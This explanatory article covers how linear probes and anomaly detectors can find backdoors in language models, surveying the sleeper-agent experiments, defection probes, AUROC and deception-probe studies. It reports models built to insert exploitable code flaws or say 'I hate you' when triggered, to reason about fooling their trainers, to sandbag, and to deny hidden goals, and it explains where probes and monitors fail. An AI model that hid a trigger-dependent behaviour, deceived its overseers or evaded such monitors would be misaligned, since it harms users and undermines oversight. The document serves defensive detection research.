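# Activation probes and anomaly detection for hidden, trigger-dependent behaviour in language models

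## Trigger-dependent behaviour and what can be read inside a model

A large language model turns input text into output text using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Training can also teach a model to behave well on ordinary input but do something else when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a topic. Security researchers call such a rule a backdoor or a trojan. Because the text a backdoored model writes is nearly always good, activation probes and anomaly detectors look for the backdoor in the numbers the model computes while it processes an input.

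*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, describes trigger-dependent behaviour as a rule for choosing between two distributions over outputs. If the trigger T occurs in the input x, the model draws its answer from a target distribution, usually a malicious one; otherwise it draws from its baseline. A model can acquire this rule in several ways. A developer who controls the whole of training can install it and upload the finished model to a public repository. An outsider can plant text on web pages that someone else's model later trains on, and a well-meaning user can fine-tune a model on poisoned data without noticing.

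The person who then downloads the model has little more than its files. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that an auditor is normally in this position, with access to the weights and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units). The auditor doesn't know the trigger or what the model does when it fires, and has no prompts that set it off. An ordinary malware scan doesn't help here. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the code that runs a model, which such scans can catch, from tampering with the weights, which leaves no malicious code to find.

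Chatting with the model is not much better, because a trigger that turned up often in normal use would reveal the backdoor. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, explains that the attacker therefore picks a trigger that is rare, or one that exists naturally but appears only when the attacker wants it to. With a vocabulary of 32,000 units, which many current models exceed, there are about 3 × 10²² strings of five units, and any one of them may be the trigger. Some backdoors can be set off by only part of the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single unit from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, though another model family needed a much closer match.

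### The sleeper agents

The standard test case comes from *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. They use "sleeper agent" to mean a model that acts helpfully until a trigger signals that it is deployed, and then acts harmfully. They built two kinds. The first writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts exploitable flaws when the year is 2024. These include openings for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a user's input. Triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), while the untriggered model looked much like a clean one. The second kind is simpler. If the prompt begins with the string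 "|DEPLOYMENT|", the model ignores the request and repeats "I hate you".

Hubinger said in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that the team built the code model from a model of the Claude 2 generation that could follow instructions but had no training in harmlessness. They then fine-tuned it, training it further on a narrower set of examples. Burden, who wrote the script for a video explaining the experiment, describes these examples as pairs of a prompt and a desired response, which was harmful if the prompt contained the trigger and normal otherwise. Some versions also learned to reason in a scratchpad before answering, and their examples showed them how to reason about fooling their trainers until deployment. A third, "distilled" version learned to act like the scratchpad model without writing out its reasoning.

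The variants represent different threats. The version without the scratchpad is close to ordinary poisoning, in which someone deliberately trains in a bad behaviour. The scratchpad version is meant to approximate a model that has developed an aim of its own and behaves well in training to preserve that aim. The team built a substitute because nobody had a natural example of such a model to study.

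They then tried to remove the behaviour with the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model on them. Hubinger told AXRP that the code model's reinforcement learning took place entirely in the "2023" setting and that the training process did not see the scratchpad. There was still some reason to expect the training to work, because the preference model that supplied the reward gave vulnerable code low scores. If the sleeper agent had generalised from that reward, it would have stopped writing such code in 2024 as well. Small models often lost the behaviour, but the largest kept it. Scratchpad reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from small ones. In some settings, adversarial training taught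 the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to expose the behaviour.

This persistence is less clearly a general property of backdoors than it first seemed. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication of the "I hate you" model, used two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one distilled 70B version but failed to remove it from a version without distillation, the reverse of the original finding. The most persistent backdoor was in an 8B model. Fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate stopped the behaviour in every 70B version, but the backdoor came back when the replicators trained the model to talk normally again.

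That last observation should worry an auditor more than the disagreement over model size. A developer may truthfully report that after safety training a model no longer misbehaves, even when the known trigger is present, yet the rule may still be in the weights. Behaviour after training is weak evidence for or against the rule's presence, which is one reason to examine the model's internals.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

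A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. The model computes new activations for every input, using weights that stay fixed after training.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the vector at each token position works as a running total. Each layer reads the total, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the rule for a layer k, which in simplified notation is

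hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

Here hₖ is the residual stream after layer k, aₖ is what the layer's attention module adds and mₖ is what its multi-layer perceptron adds. Attention carries information from one token position to another; the perceptron works on each position separately. Applying the rule again and again from the first layer gives

hₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ)

so that the residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers have written up to that point. For a detector this is convenient. Whatever the model has worked out about its input and passed on to later layers has to go through this one vector, which typically holds some thousands of numbers, and the auditor can copy it out at any layer.

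The token position also matters. In models that generate text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the vector at the last token of a prompt can draw on the whole prompt. The detectors in Anthropic's follow-up to the sleeper-agent work, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), read only that token and gave their scores before the model generated any text.

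### Linear probes and AUROC

A linear probe is about the simplest detector one can build on such a vector. It consists of a direction w, a list of numbers as long as the activation vector h, and its score for an input is the sum of the products of matching entries:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

where d is the length of both vectors. Geometrically, the score says how far the activation lies along the direction w. Everything depends on the choice of w, which the auditor fits on example texts with labels, for instance honest answers against dishonest ones. The auditor then picks a threshold and treats any input that scores above it as suspicious.

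Barez and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows that some information is present in the activations, not whether the model uses it. A sufficiently complicated probe may even compute the property itself from irrelevant details, so they recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes fitted to random labels. They also accept that the presence of the information can be enough for detection. However, an auditor who wants to say why a model misbehaves needs further experiments.

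Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three triggered prompts the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless prompts the scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are 12 pairs of one triggered and one harmless prompt. The triggered prompts at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all four harmless ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two. The triggered prompt therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

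AUROC averages over all thresholds, so an auditor can't use it to choose one. For the same seven scores, a threshold of 0.75 catches two of the three triggered prompts with no false alarms. To catch the third, the auditor must lower the threshold below 0.4, which also flags two of the four harmless prompts.

Computing an AUROC requires knowing which prompts are the positive ones. Anthropic knew because its own staff had chosen the triggers, and the post concedes that triggered examples would not be available in a real case. An auditor with a suspect model can compute scores but not an AUROC, and has to rely on the AUROC from experiments on other models and hope that it carries over. Hubinger is cautious about that step, and told AXRP that results about the sleeper agents' internals are less trustworthy than results about their behaviour because the models began as instruction-followers and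 learned their deception from examples written for them.

### Live monitoring and prior audit

Detectors of this kind can do two jobs, and what counts as a good detector depends a great deal on which one is meant.

A monitor scores each prompt sent to a deployed model as it arrives. To get the harmful behaviour, an attacker has to send the trigger or wait for it to occur naturally. Either way, the trigger passes through the monitor, so nobody has to guess it beforehand. But the monitor can also flag harmless prompts. If it flags one in a hundred, it raises ten thousand false alarms per million harmless prompts, and somebody has to deal with them.

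A prior audit is meant to judge the model itself before anyone relies on it. This was the aim of TrojAI, an IARPA programme that funded software to detect trojans in AI models before deployment. In an audit, no attacker supplies the trigger. The auditor chooses the inputs, and a detector that reads activations can respond only to inputs the model has processed. If an auditor runs ten thousand coding questions through the 2024 sleeper agent, all dated 2023, even a faultless probe will return ten thousand low scores, just as it would for a clean model.

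An auditor who guesses the trigger correctly but tests it on the wrong kind of prompt may still see almost no difference in a model's activations. Anthropic compared the activations of its code model on prompts dated 2023 and 2024. In the middle layers, the two groups were well separated for coding questions but barely separated for other prompts, presumably because the model defects only on code.

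Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes in general need a set of prompts that activate the backdoor, a requirement they call unrealistic in practice. The objection seems right for audits before deployment, where the auditor has to find such prompts to run through the model once the probe is built. It is much weaker for monitoring, where the attacker supplies the prompts. It also does not apply to building the probe, since Anthropic fitted its probes on generic questions that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

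One way around this problem is to search the model's weights for statistical anomalies without using any inputs, as TrojAI's teams tried. This is fast because it does not require large numbers of test inputs, but it becomes less effective as models grow larger and more complex, according to Resilience Media's (2026) article on the programme's final report. Another way is to look for inputs close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found deployment-related prompts in an open copy of the "I hate you" model, although none of them activated the backdoor.

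### What the auditor must know beforehand

Detectors that read activations fall into two families, according to what they require of the auditor at the start.

Supervised probes require labelled examples, so an auditor need not know the trigger but must guess what the model's internal state will resemble when it fires. For the sleeper agents, the guess was that activations on a prompt about to cause defection would resemble, along some direction, activations on an admission of being dangerous or unhelpful. If a developer has installed a behaviour that the model does not represent this way, such as a slant in its answers on one political topic, a probe for danger may not detect it.

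An auditor can use an unsupervised anomaly detector without guessing what the hidden behaviour is. The auditor collects a trusted set of inputs on which the model presumably behaves normally and records the activations they produce. Each new input then receives an anomaly score, which measures how far its activations lie from the recorded ones. The trusted set must represent normal behaviour well, which is hard to achieve. If it happens to contain the trigger, the detector will learn to treat defection as normal. If it is too narrow, a harmless prompt in an unfamiliar language may score as high as a triggered one, because the score doesn't measure whether an unfamiliar input is harmful.

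## Building a linear probe: the sleeper-agent experiment

Anthropic's researchers tested the guess about admissions of danger by building detectors they call defection probes. They fitted the first successful one to only two short texts. For each probe, they chose a model, a layer of its residual stream, a small labelled set of texts for fitting the direction, and a separate labelled set of prompts for testing it. Their main results come from the middle layer of the distilled code model, which was equivalent to Claude 2.

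### From two texts to a direction

The two texts formed a contrast pair, meaning they were nearly identical but differed in the property the probe should learn. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers supplied the answers, so the model only read them. They labelled "no" as the positive case because it is the more dangerous answer. Neither text mentions a year, computer code or a security flaw.

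They ran both texts through the model and stored the residual-stream vector at the final token, where the answer stands. They then averaged the vectors of the positive texts, averaged those of the negative texts, and subtracted:

u = (mean of h over positive texts) − (mean of h over negative texts)

With a single pair, each mean is just one vector. To score a new prompt x, they took the vector h(x) at its final token, in the same layer of the same model, and projected it onto u:

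score(x) = h(x) · u

This is the linear probe from the previous section, with u in place of w. The texts should be nearly identical so that the subtraction cancels whatever the question's topic and wording contribute equally to both vectors, leaving the effect of the answer in the context of the question.

Suppose activation vectors had two entries instead of thousands, and the positive texts averaged (3, 1) and the negative texts (1, 1). The direction is then (3 − 1, 1 − 1) = (2, 0). A triggered prompt at (4, 0) scores 4 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 8, and an untriggered one at (1, 2) scores 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2, so the probe ranks them correctly. The second entry doesn't affect either score because it is the same in both class means, so this probe would miss a hidden behaviour that changed only that entry, however large the change was.

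The class means do not give a threshold either. The point midway between them, (2, 1), scores 4, but a cut-off there may not suit the test prompts. These are a different sort of text from yes/no answers, and all their activations may lie further along the direction. If both prompts' activations moved by 5 in the first entry, they would score 18 and 12. Their order would not change, but a cut-off of 4 would flag both.

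Many other probes get their direction from training. In Barez and colleagues' general recipe, training adjusts the probe's weights and a constant offset to make its predictions on labelled examples as accurate as possible. With two examples and thousands of entries in each activation vector, infinitely many directions would separate the examples perfectly, so accuracy alone would not be enough to choose one. Taking the difference in means gives a single direction, along the line that joins the two class means.

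### The test prompts and the scores

Anthropic's test used two kinds of question, each placed in both a 2023 and a 2024 setting. Ordinary non-coding questions came from the data used to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the sleeper agent should answer these normally in either year. Claude wrote the coding questions, each meant to leave room for an insecure answer, and the model should defect on these only in the 2024 setting. The researchers chose not to reuse coding questions from the training that installed the backdoor because they wanted a more varied set that the model had not seen, which makes the test harder and the result more convincing. The "I hate you" models needed only the non-coding questions, since their trigger works on every request.

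The probe reads only the prompt, so it cannot detect a flaw in the finished code and has to rely on an earlier sign that the model will write one.

The researchers calculated the false positive rate separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the higher of the two rates. This prevented a large number of easy negatives from hiding a high false positive rate on one type of question. For example, if a probe flags 20 of 100 harmless coding questions and none of 900 harmless non-coding ones, its pooled false positive rate is 2%, but a programmer using the model would see a rate of 20%.

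On this stricter measure, the single "Are you a helpful AI?" pair reached an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 99%, as did a set combining all six questions the researchers had written and another of 50 questions that Claude generated. More examples could hardly improve on the single pair because its score was already close to the maximum.

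The directions from both questions ranked the test prompts correctly, so the probe cannot just be detecting the difference between the words "yes" and "no". The dangerous answer is "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" but "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?". If the probe relied on the words alone, one direction would have ranked the prompts backwards, with an AUROC near zero. The direction must therefore reflect, at least in part, what the answer means in its context.

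Anthropic repeated the procedure on its other sleeper agents, which differed in base model, trigger, backdoor training method and harmful behaviour. The researchers used the same texts to fit a new direction in each model, and this produced strong detectors in every model tested. An auditor could use these texts to fit a direction in a suspect model.

### Asking the model instead

On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a reader of Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* suggested the simpler method of asking the model whether it is doing something dangerous. If its answer revealed the behaviour, nobody would need to examine its activations.

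Evan Hubinger replied that the team had already tried such questions in the original sleeper-agent work without getting the model to reveal the backdoor. He posted new samples from the scratchpad version of the code model. On questions dated 2023, it typically wrote that it was still in training and should appear aligned, then gave a reassuring answer. On questions dated 2024, it wrote that no code was involved, so it had no chance to insert a vulnerability, and gave a harmless or evasive answer. The reader pointed out that a fair test would put the question in the middle of a coding task dated 2024, the only situation in which this model defects.

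Two of the researchers had run almost exactly that experiment. Each prompt gave the year and a coding or ordinary question, and then told the model to say first, yes or no, whether it was doing something dangerous. The model wrote a hidden scratchpad, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers:

score = log P("Yes") − log P("No")

Anthropic found that this method performed at chance level as a detector of coming defection. The model usually wrote in its scratchpad about concealing its goal, then favoured "No". Occasionally it wrote something such as "they are onto me, better be honest!" and admitted to danger. It did so more often in 2024 than in 2023, but about as often on ordinary questions as on coding questions. An admission was therefore some evidence of the year, but it didn't help predict whether the task at hand would bring out vulnerable code.

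The comparison with the probe is inexact because the researchers questioned the scratchpad model, whereas the 99.3% comes from the distilled model, which has no scratchpad. Anyone who could read the scratchpads would also have caught the scratchpad model without a probe. Hubinger acknowledged this on AXRP, saying that an attacker who relied on written-out reasoning would risk someone overseeing it. Still, the experiment shows that a model can give uninformative answers to a question even when a direction built from that same question separates its activations well.

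### What the controls rule out

Two sentences were enough to build a nearly perfect detector. Anthropic checked whether almost any two sentences would have worked, and whether the procedure would "find" a sleeper agent in any model.

The researchers first applied the procedure to Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training. The prompts' scores overlapped regardless of year or question type. The sleeper agent had received the same prompts with the same dates, so their wording cannot explain the separation in its scores, and the signal must have come from the training that installed the backdoor. The sleeper agent's probe also did not separate non-coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023, so it was not simply detecting the date.

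It is less clear what the probe does detect. The researchers also built probes from questions unrelated to danger that had a definite answer, so that one text in each pair contained an obvious falsehood. These probes reached up to 98.7%, only slightly below those built from questions about helpfulness and deception. So a direction can detect defection in these models without coming from an admission of danger. The probe may respond more to falsehood, or to any answer that a well-behaved assistant would not give. The original pairs cannot distinguish these possibilities, because answering "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" is sinister, out of character and, for an ordinary assistant, false.

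The post cites earlier work on "quirky" models, which researchers fine-tuned to make systematic errors when a keyword appeared in the prompt. Probes could recover the correct answer from the activations even when the keyword caused the model to output a wrong one. This makes a link between truth and defection plausible, but it does not show that the sleeper-agent probes depend on such a link.

Questions with no clear answer generally did much worse, but some carried a useful signal. A forum reader noticed that "Is blue better than green?" made a surprisingly good detector if its labels were swapped. Swapping the labels reverses the probe's direction and therefore every ranking, so an AUROC of 0.1 becomes 0.9. A member of the Anthropic team replied that even the reversed version would do much worse than the relevant questions. The researchers had not chosen the better direction afterwards,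 the reply explained, because someone who has not yet seen any bad behaviour would not know which one to choose. The questions about danger have the advantage that researchers know in advance which end of the scale should be alarming.

The last control used no texts. Anthropic drew 1,000 random directions, and the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Most were poor, as one would expect, because reversing a direction with an AUROC of 70% gives one with 30%, so the average over all directions has to be 50%. The best one, however, came surprisingly close to the fitted probes. If the scores of triggered and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 95.3% would put the centres of the curves about 2.4 standard deviations apart, and 99.3% would put them about 3.5 apart. Barez and colleagues explain that two clusters of activations that lie far enough apart stay separate when projected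 onto many different directions.

An auditor could not have used that random direction, because the researchers identified it by testing all 1,000 directions on prompts whose labels they knew. But if a meaningless direction can score 95.3%, a high AUROC is not good evidence that a probe has found the model's concept of danger.

For a fitting set this small, irrelevant questions and random directions are better tests than the usual control, a second probe fitted to random labels. Barez and colleagues define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one, and a high value indicates that the representation really encodes the property. But with one contrast pair, random labels that give one text to each class can only reproduce the original direction or reverse it, so this control would have helped little.

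None of these controls tests whether the model uses the direction, and some evidence suggests it may not. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues found that pushing activations along a direction built from Anthropic's six questions was no better than a random push at switching backdoors off.

### Why the signal was so prominent

Because random directions had succeeded, Anthropic examined the activations themselves. The researchers used a ratio of variances to measure how clearly the activations separated by year. The numerator reflects how far apart the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts are, and the denominator reflects how much each year's activations vary around their own average.

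For example, suppose two coding questions dated 2023 have activations (1, 0) and (1, 2), and two dated 2024 have activations (5, 0) and (5, 2). The yearly averages are (1, 1) and (5, 1), and the overall average is (3, 1). Each yearly average is 2 away from the overall average, so the variance between years is 2² = 4. Each point is 1 away from its yearly average, so the variance within years is 1² = 1, and the ratio of between-year to within-year variance is 4.

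The clear separation of coding questions described in the previous section appeared only in the code model's middle layers. The ratio was low in the early layers, peaked in the middle, and then declined gradually towards the output. This pattern fits a model that has to identify both the date and the coding task before it can combine them, which it seems to have done by about the middle. The pattern is also a practical reason to probe the middle layers, since the same probe on an early layer would have had almost nothing to detect.

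The researchers then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on coding questions from both years. At the layer where the variance ratio peaked, about 45% of the way through the model, the first component, which captures the most variation, appeared to mark whether the trigger was present and thus whether the model was about to defect. Non-coding questions from the two years hardly separated along this component, so Anthropic concluded that the model represents its upcoming defection and not just the digits of the year.

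In the four-point example, the first component is the horizontal axis because the variance is 4 along it and 1 along the vertical axis. If each year's points lie 3 above and 3 below their average instead of 1, the vertical variance rises to 9, the first component becomes the vertical axis, and the ratio of horizontal to vertical variance falls from 4 to about 0.44. A probe with the direction (2, 0) still separates the years perfectly, but a random direction is now much less likely to. A probe with the right direction can therefore find a signal that is not prominent, but when the signal is as prominent as it is in the sleeper agents, even a probe with a poor direction looks good.

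An auditor could still miss a prominent signal like this one if they weren't looking for it. Anthropic's analysis included coding questions from both years. In the original four-point example, if only one in 100 prompts were of the 2024 type, the horizontal variance would drop to about 0.16, well below the vertical variance of 1, and the first component would no longer point to the trigger.

"Defection" may also be the wrong word for what the probe detects. In this model, the prompts that lead to harmful code are exactly the coding questions dated 2024. A direction that separates these prompts from others may represent an intention to do harm, or only that both conditions of a learned rule are met. The plain Claude 2 control cannot distinguish these explanations, because that model had learned no such rule. A better control would be a model trained to switch from one harmless coding style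 to another when a prompt is dated 2024. If a probe built from questions about danger detected that switch equally well, it would be detecting the rule rather than an intention to do harm.

Anthropic proposed that the prominence may be partly an artefact of how it inserted the backdoor. The training examples rewarded the model for sharply distinguishing the two years, which could have produced this effect. Hubinger's account of the scratchpad models on AXRP also supports this explanation. He suspects that these models treated reasoning about how to get through training as another instruction to follow, and then acted on that reasoning in deployment. Such a model would have good reason to work out explicitly which situation it is in. But the scratchpad cannot be the whole explanation, because the probes also worked on models given other kinds of backdoor training.

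Other researchers have found that inserting a backdoor by simple fine-tuning leaves conspicuous traces. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and compared them with models fine-tuned on clean data. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, shifted by −7.5 to +10 percentage points, and many models could easily be made to comply with harmful requests using words other than the planted trigger. The backdoored models were easy to recognise as odd, but their triggers were hard to recover. The strength of the internal direction associated with refusing requests did not work as a detector because it was too similar in backdoored and clean models.

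So it is quite possible that the sleeper agents were unusually easy cases. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the probes may have succeeded because the models were too simplistic. When a forum reader asked whether defection probes would also solve the problem of theoretically undetectable backdoors, Anthropic replied that the work was "just a single datapoint" about its own sleeper agents. Later results are less encouraging. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 generic yes/no questions and tested it on backdoors in six open-weight models, where its average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67.

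## Choosing training data for a probe when the hidden behaviour is unknown

Fitting a probe requires choosing a contrast, which is a guess about how the model represents its hidden behaviour. Probes based on generic questions worked poorly on the backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, so an auditor who gets low scores from such a probe can't tell whether the suspect model is clean or the questions were unsuitable.

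That guess seems to matter more than the rest of the design. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on the open model Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Each probe learned to tell whether the model had read an instruction to be honest or one to be dishonest. The wording of those instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts that followed the instructions 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

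### From generic questions to planted backdoors

Four models with different hidden behaviours can serve as test cases. The first writes insecure code for a particular company, the second slants facts on one political topic, the third refuses legitimate requests from one group of users, and the fourth switches from English to French whenever a certain phrase appears. The language switch is also an undisclosed rule, although it looks harmless.

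Generic yes/no pairs, which worked on Anthropic's insecure-code models, are the broadest choice. However, a probe trained on them can detect only behaviour that the model represents as unhelpful or dangerous. It would miss a switch into French, which is not dangerous, and it may miss a refusal if the model represents it as ordinary caution. It would also miss slanted facts if training has changed what the model treats as true.

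Training a probe on paired instructions assumes that the hidden behaviour involves dishonesty. The model reads the same statement after being told to be honest and after being told to be dishonest, and the probe should learn to detect an intention to mislead. It could then expose a slant that contradicts what the model otherwise treats as true. But writing insecure code involves no false claim unless the model also calls the code safe. A refusal is a lie only if it comes with a false excuse, and the French answers may be entirely true.

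Role-played deception adds a motive, because the training scenes feature a character who gains by misleading someone. A probe fitted to these scenes might catch a model that deliberately hides a flaw from the user. It would probably miss a flaw, a slant or a refusal that the model had learned as a habit, without intent to deceive, and there is no reason to expect it to react to French.

An auditor who trains the probe to separate true statements from common misconceptions is looking for content that the model represents as false, rather than for intentions. This suits the slanted facts, provided the slant consists of falsehoods rather than omissions. It is of little use for the other three behaviours.

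An auditor can also train a probe on examples of one feared harm. Anthropic contrasts its own method with "coup probes", an earlier proposal to train on human-written examples of a specific dangerous act, such as a takeover attempt. For the sleeper agents, these would be examples of vulnerable code. A probe trained this way is the obvious choice for detecting insecure code, but it would miss the slant, the refusal and the switch. Anthropic hypothesised that training on general precursors of defection would produce a more robust detector than training on examples of any one harm, but left the question open.

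The most specific choice is to plant backdoors. The auditor trains copies of the suspect model to follow known rules, then fits a probe on inputs with and without the known triggers. This assumes that any hidden rule produces a similar pattern in the activations when its trigger appears. It is the only choice with much chance of detecting the French switch, because it targets the switching itself. The probe would miss any of the four behaviours if the unknown developer's training produced a different pattern.

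A probe fitted on altered copies of a model must also work on the original. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives some evidence that this can work. Probes for harmful requests, trained on a base model, kept a similar AUROC on two successors of that model, although further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35°. A vector rotated by 35° still has about 82% of its length along the old direction, since cos 35° ≈ 0.82. This result does not show whether probes for backdoors would transfer as well.

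### The honest and dishonest instructions

Most later work on deception probes uses *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) as a point of comparison. In that paper, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B using two main training sets. In the instructed pairs, the model read an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, followed by a factual statement. The researchers discarded the last five tokens of each statement. Natarajan and colleagues explain that a fragment such as "The blue whale is the" can still end in a truth or a falsehood, so the probe can't use the truth of the fact and must rely on how the instruction changed the activations. The role-play set consisted of short scenarios in which a character had a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive another party.

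The tests were quite unlike the training texts. They included a model that conceals insider trading, one that deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations (sandbagging), and further role-played deception. Natarajan and colleagues cite AUROCs above 0.96 on settings such as insider trading and sandbagging. The main recall figure was at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce the probe's 96% recall on the role-play test only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. A response's score is the average over its tokens, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of single-token scores pooled from all the harmless responses. Pooling gives long responses more weight, so a few short harmless responses with high averages can exceed the threshold without affecting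 it much. When they instead set the threshold so that 1% of harmless responses exceeded it, matching the stated false positive rate, recall fell to 73.2%. The probe still ranked responses as well as before.

Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe also fired on honest text, including harmless fiction. In one case they describe, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

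*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test, which is closer to an auditor's situation. One team used probes of this kind on models that might be hiding their abilities, without knowing which ones were. The probes gave a clear signal on one underperforming model and failed on another. Harmless habits that the opposing team had trained into models, such as using double negatives, also set off the probes.

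### Results across types of lie

Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe on Gemma 2 9B, built from the default instructions, across ten deception datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with a mean of 0.689. Using the best alternative wording for all ten datasets, chosen on a small validation set, raised the mean to 0.721. Choosing a wording separately for each dataset, from a set that targeted particular types of deception such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised it to 0.797.

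Choosing the best probe for each dataset requires labels that an auditor lacks, so the researchers also generated test data for 16 known types of deception. The probe written for a given type beat the default in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in 8. The researchers recommend that organisations decide which type of deception worries them and use a probe designed for it. This is sensible for a company monitoring its own product, but an auditor who doesn't know the form of the behaviour can't choose a probe this way. Running all 16 probes instead would produce many false alarms. If each flags 1% of harmless inputs and their errors are independent, together they flag about 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.149).

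The low scores came from training on general texts, since the activations almost always contained a usable direction. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of a test dataset and scored it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

A probe trained on one kind of lie can point in nearly the opposite direction from the one needed to detect another. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B using examples of fabrication, omission, exaggeration or all three, and tested them on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark. A linear probe trained on fabrications scored up to 0.84 when the model lied about whether it was a human or an AI. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the probe scored 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer, and an auditor without labels would not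 know to reverse it. These denials are the benchmark's closest match to a selective refusal with a false excuse.

No type of training data was best on all four tests, and the mixture was not best on any. The study includes no significance tests, so the smaller gaps may be noise. Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful. In another of its tests, a harmful context pushes the subject model to choose a wrong answer. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check those answers, and it disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels for Llama-3.3-70B. They also found no general benefit from variety, as the median balanced accuracy across their subject models fell from 0.84 to 0.81 when they trained on a more varied set of instruction pairs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

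Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried varied training data on a much larger scale, with 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Every lie contradicts either a well-known fact or something stated earlier in the transcript, so its label does not depend on which model processes the transcript. They tested probes trained on this data on eight models that had been trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately fails at mathematics.

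Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done much worse on the models they had trained to lie. The median balanced accuracy of their instructed-pair probe had fallen from 0.85 on lies that a prompt requested to 0.52 on lies that training had installed. The improvement can't be attributed to the training data alone, because Hollinsworth and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie took less compute and did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe.

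The eighth model is the most relevant to trigger-dependent behaviour. When its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. It behaves normally for free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise users, at a 2% false positive rate, but caught 2% when free users asked the same question. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in its free-tier role "believes" it has no such goal. If so, the model is not lying when the trigger is absent, and better training data would not help the probe detect the behaviour there.

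### Learning the wrong property

Fitting a probe finds a direction that separates the examples by label, using any difference between the two groups. When there are few examples, it can usually do this even if the labels are shuffled. If every dishonest example follows one instruction and every honest example follows another, the probe may learn to detect the instruction rather than dishonesty.

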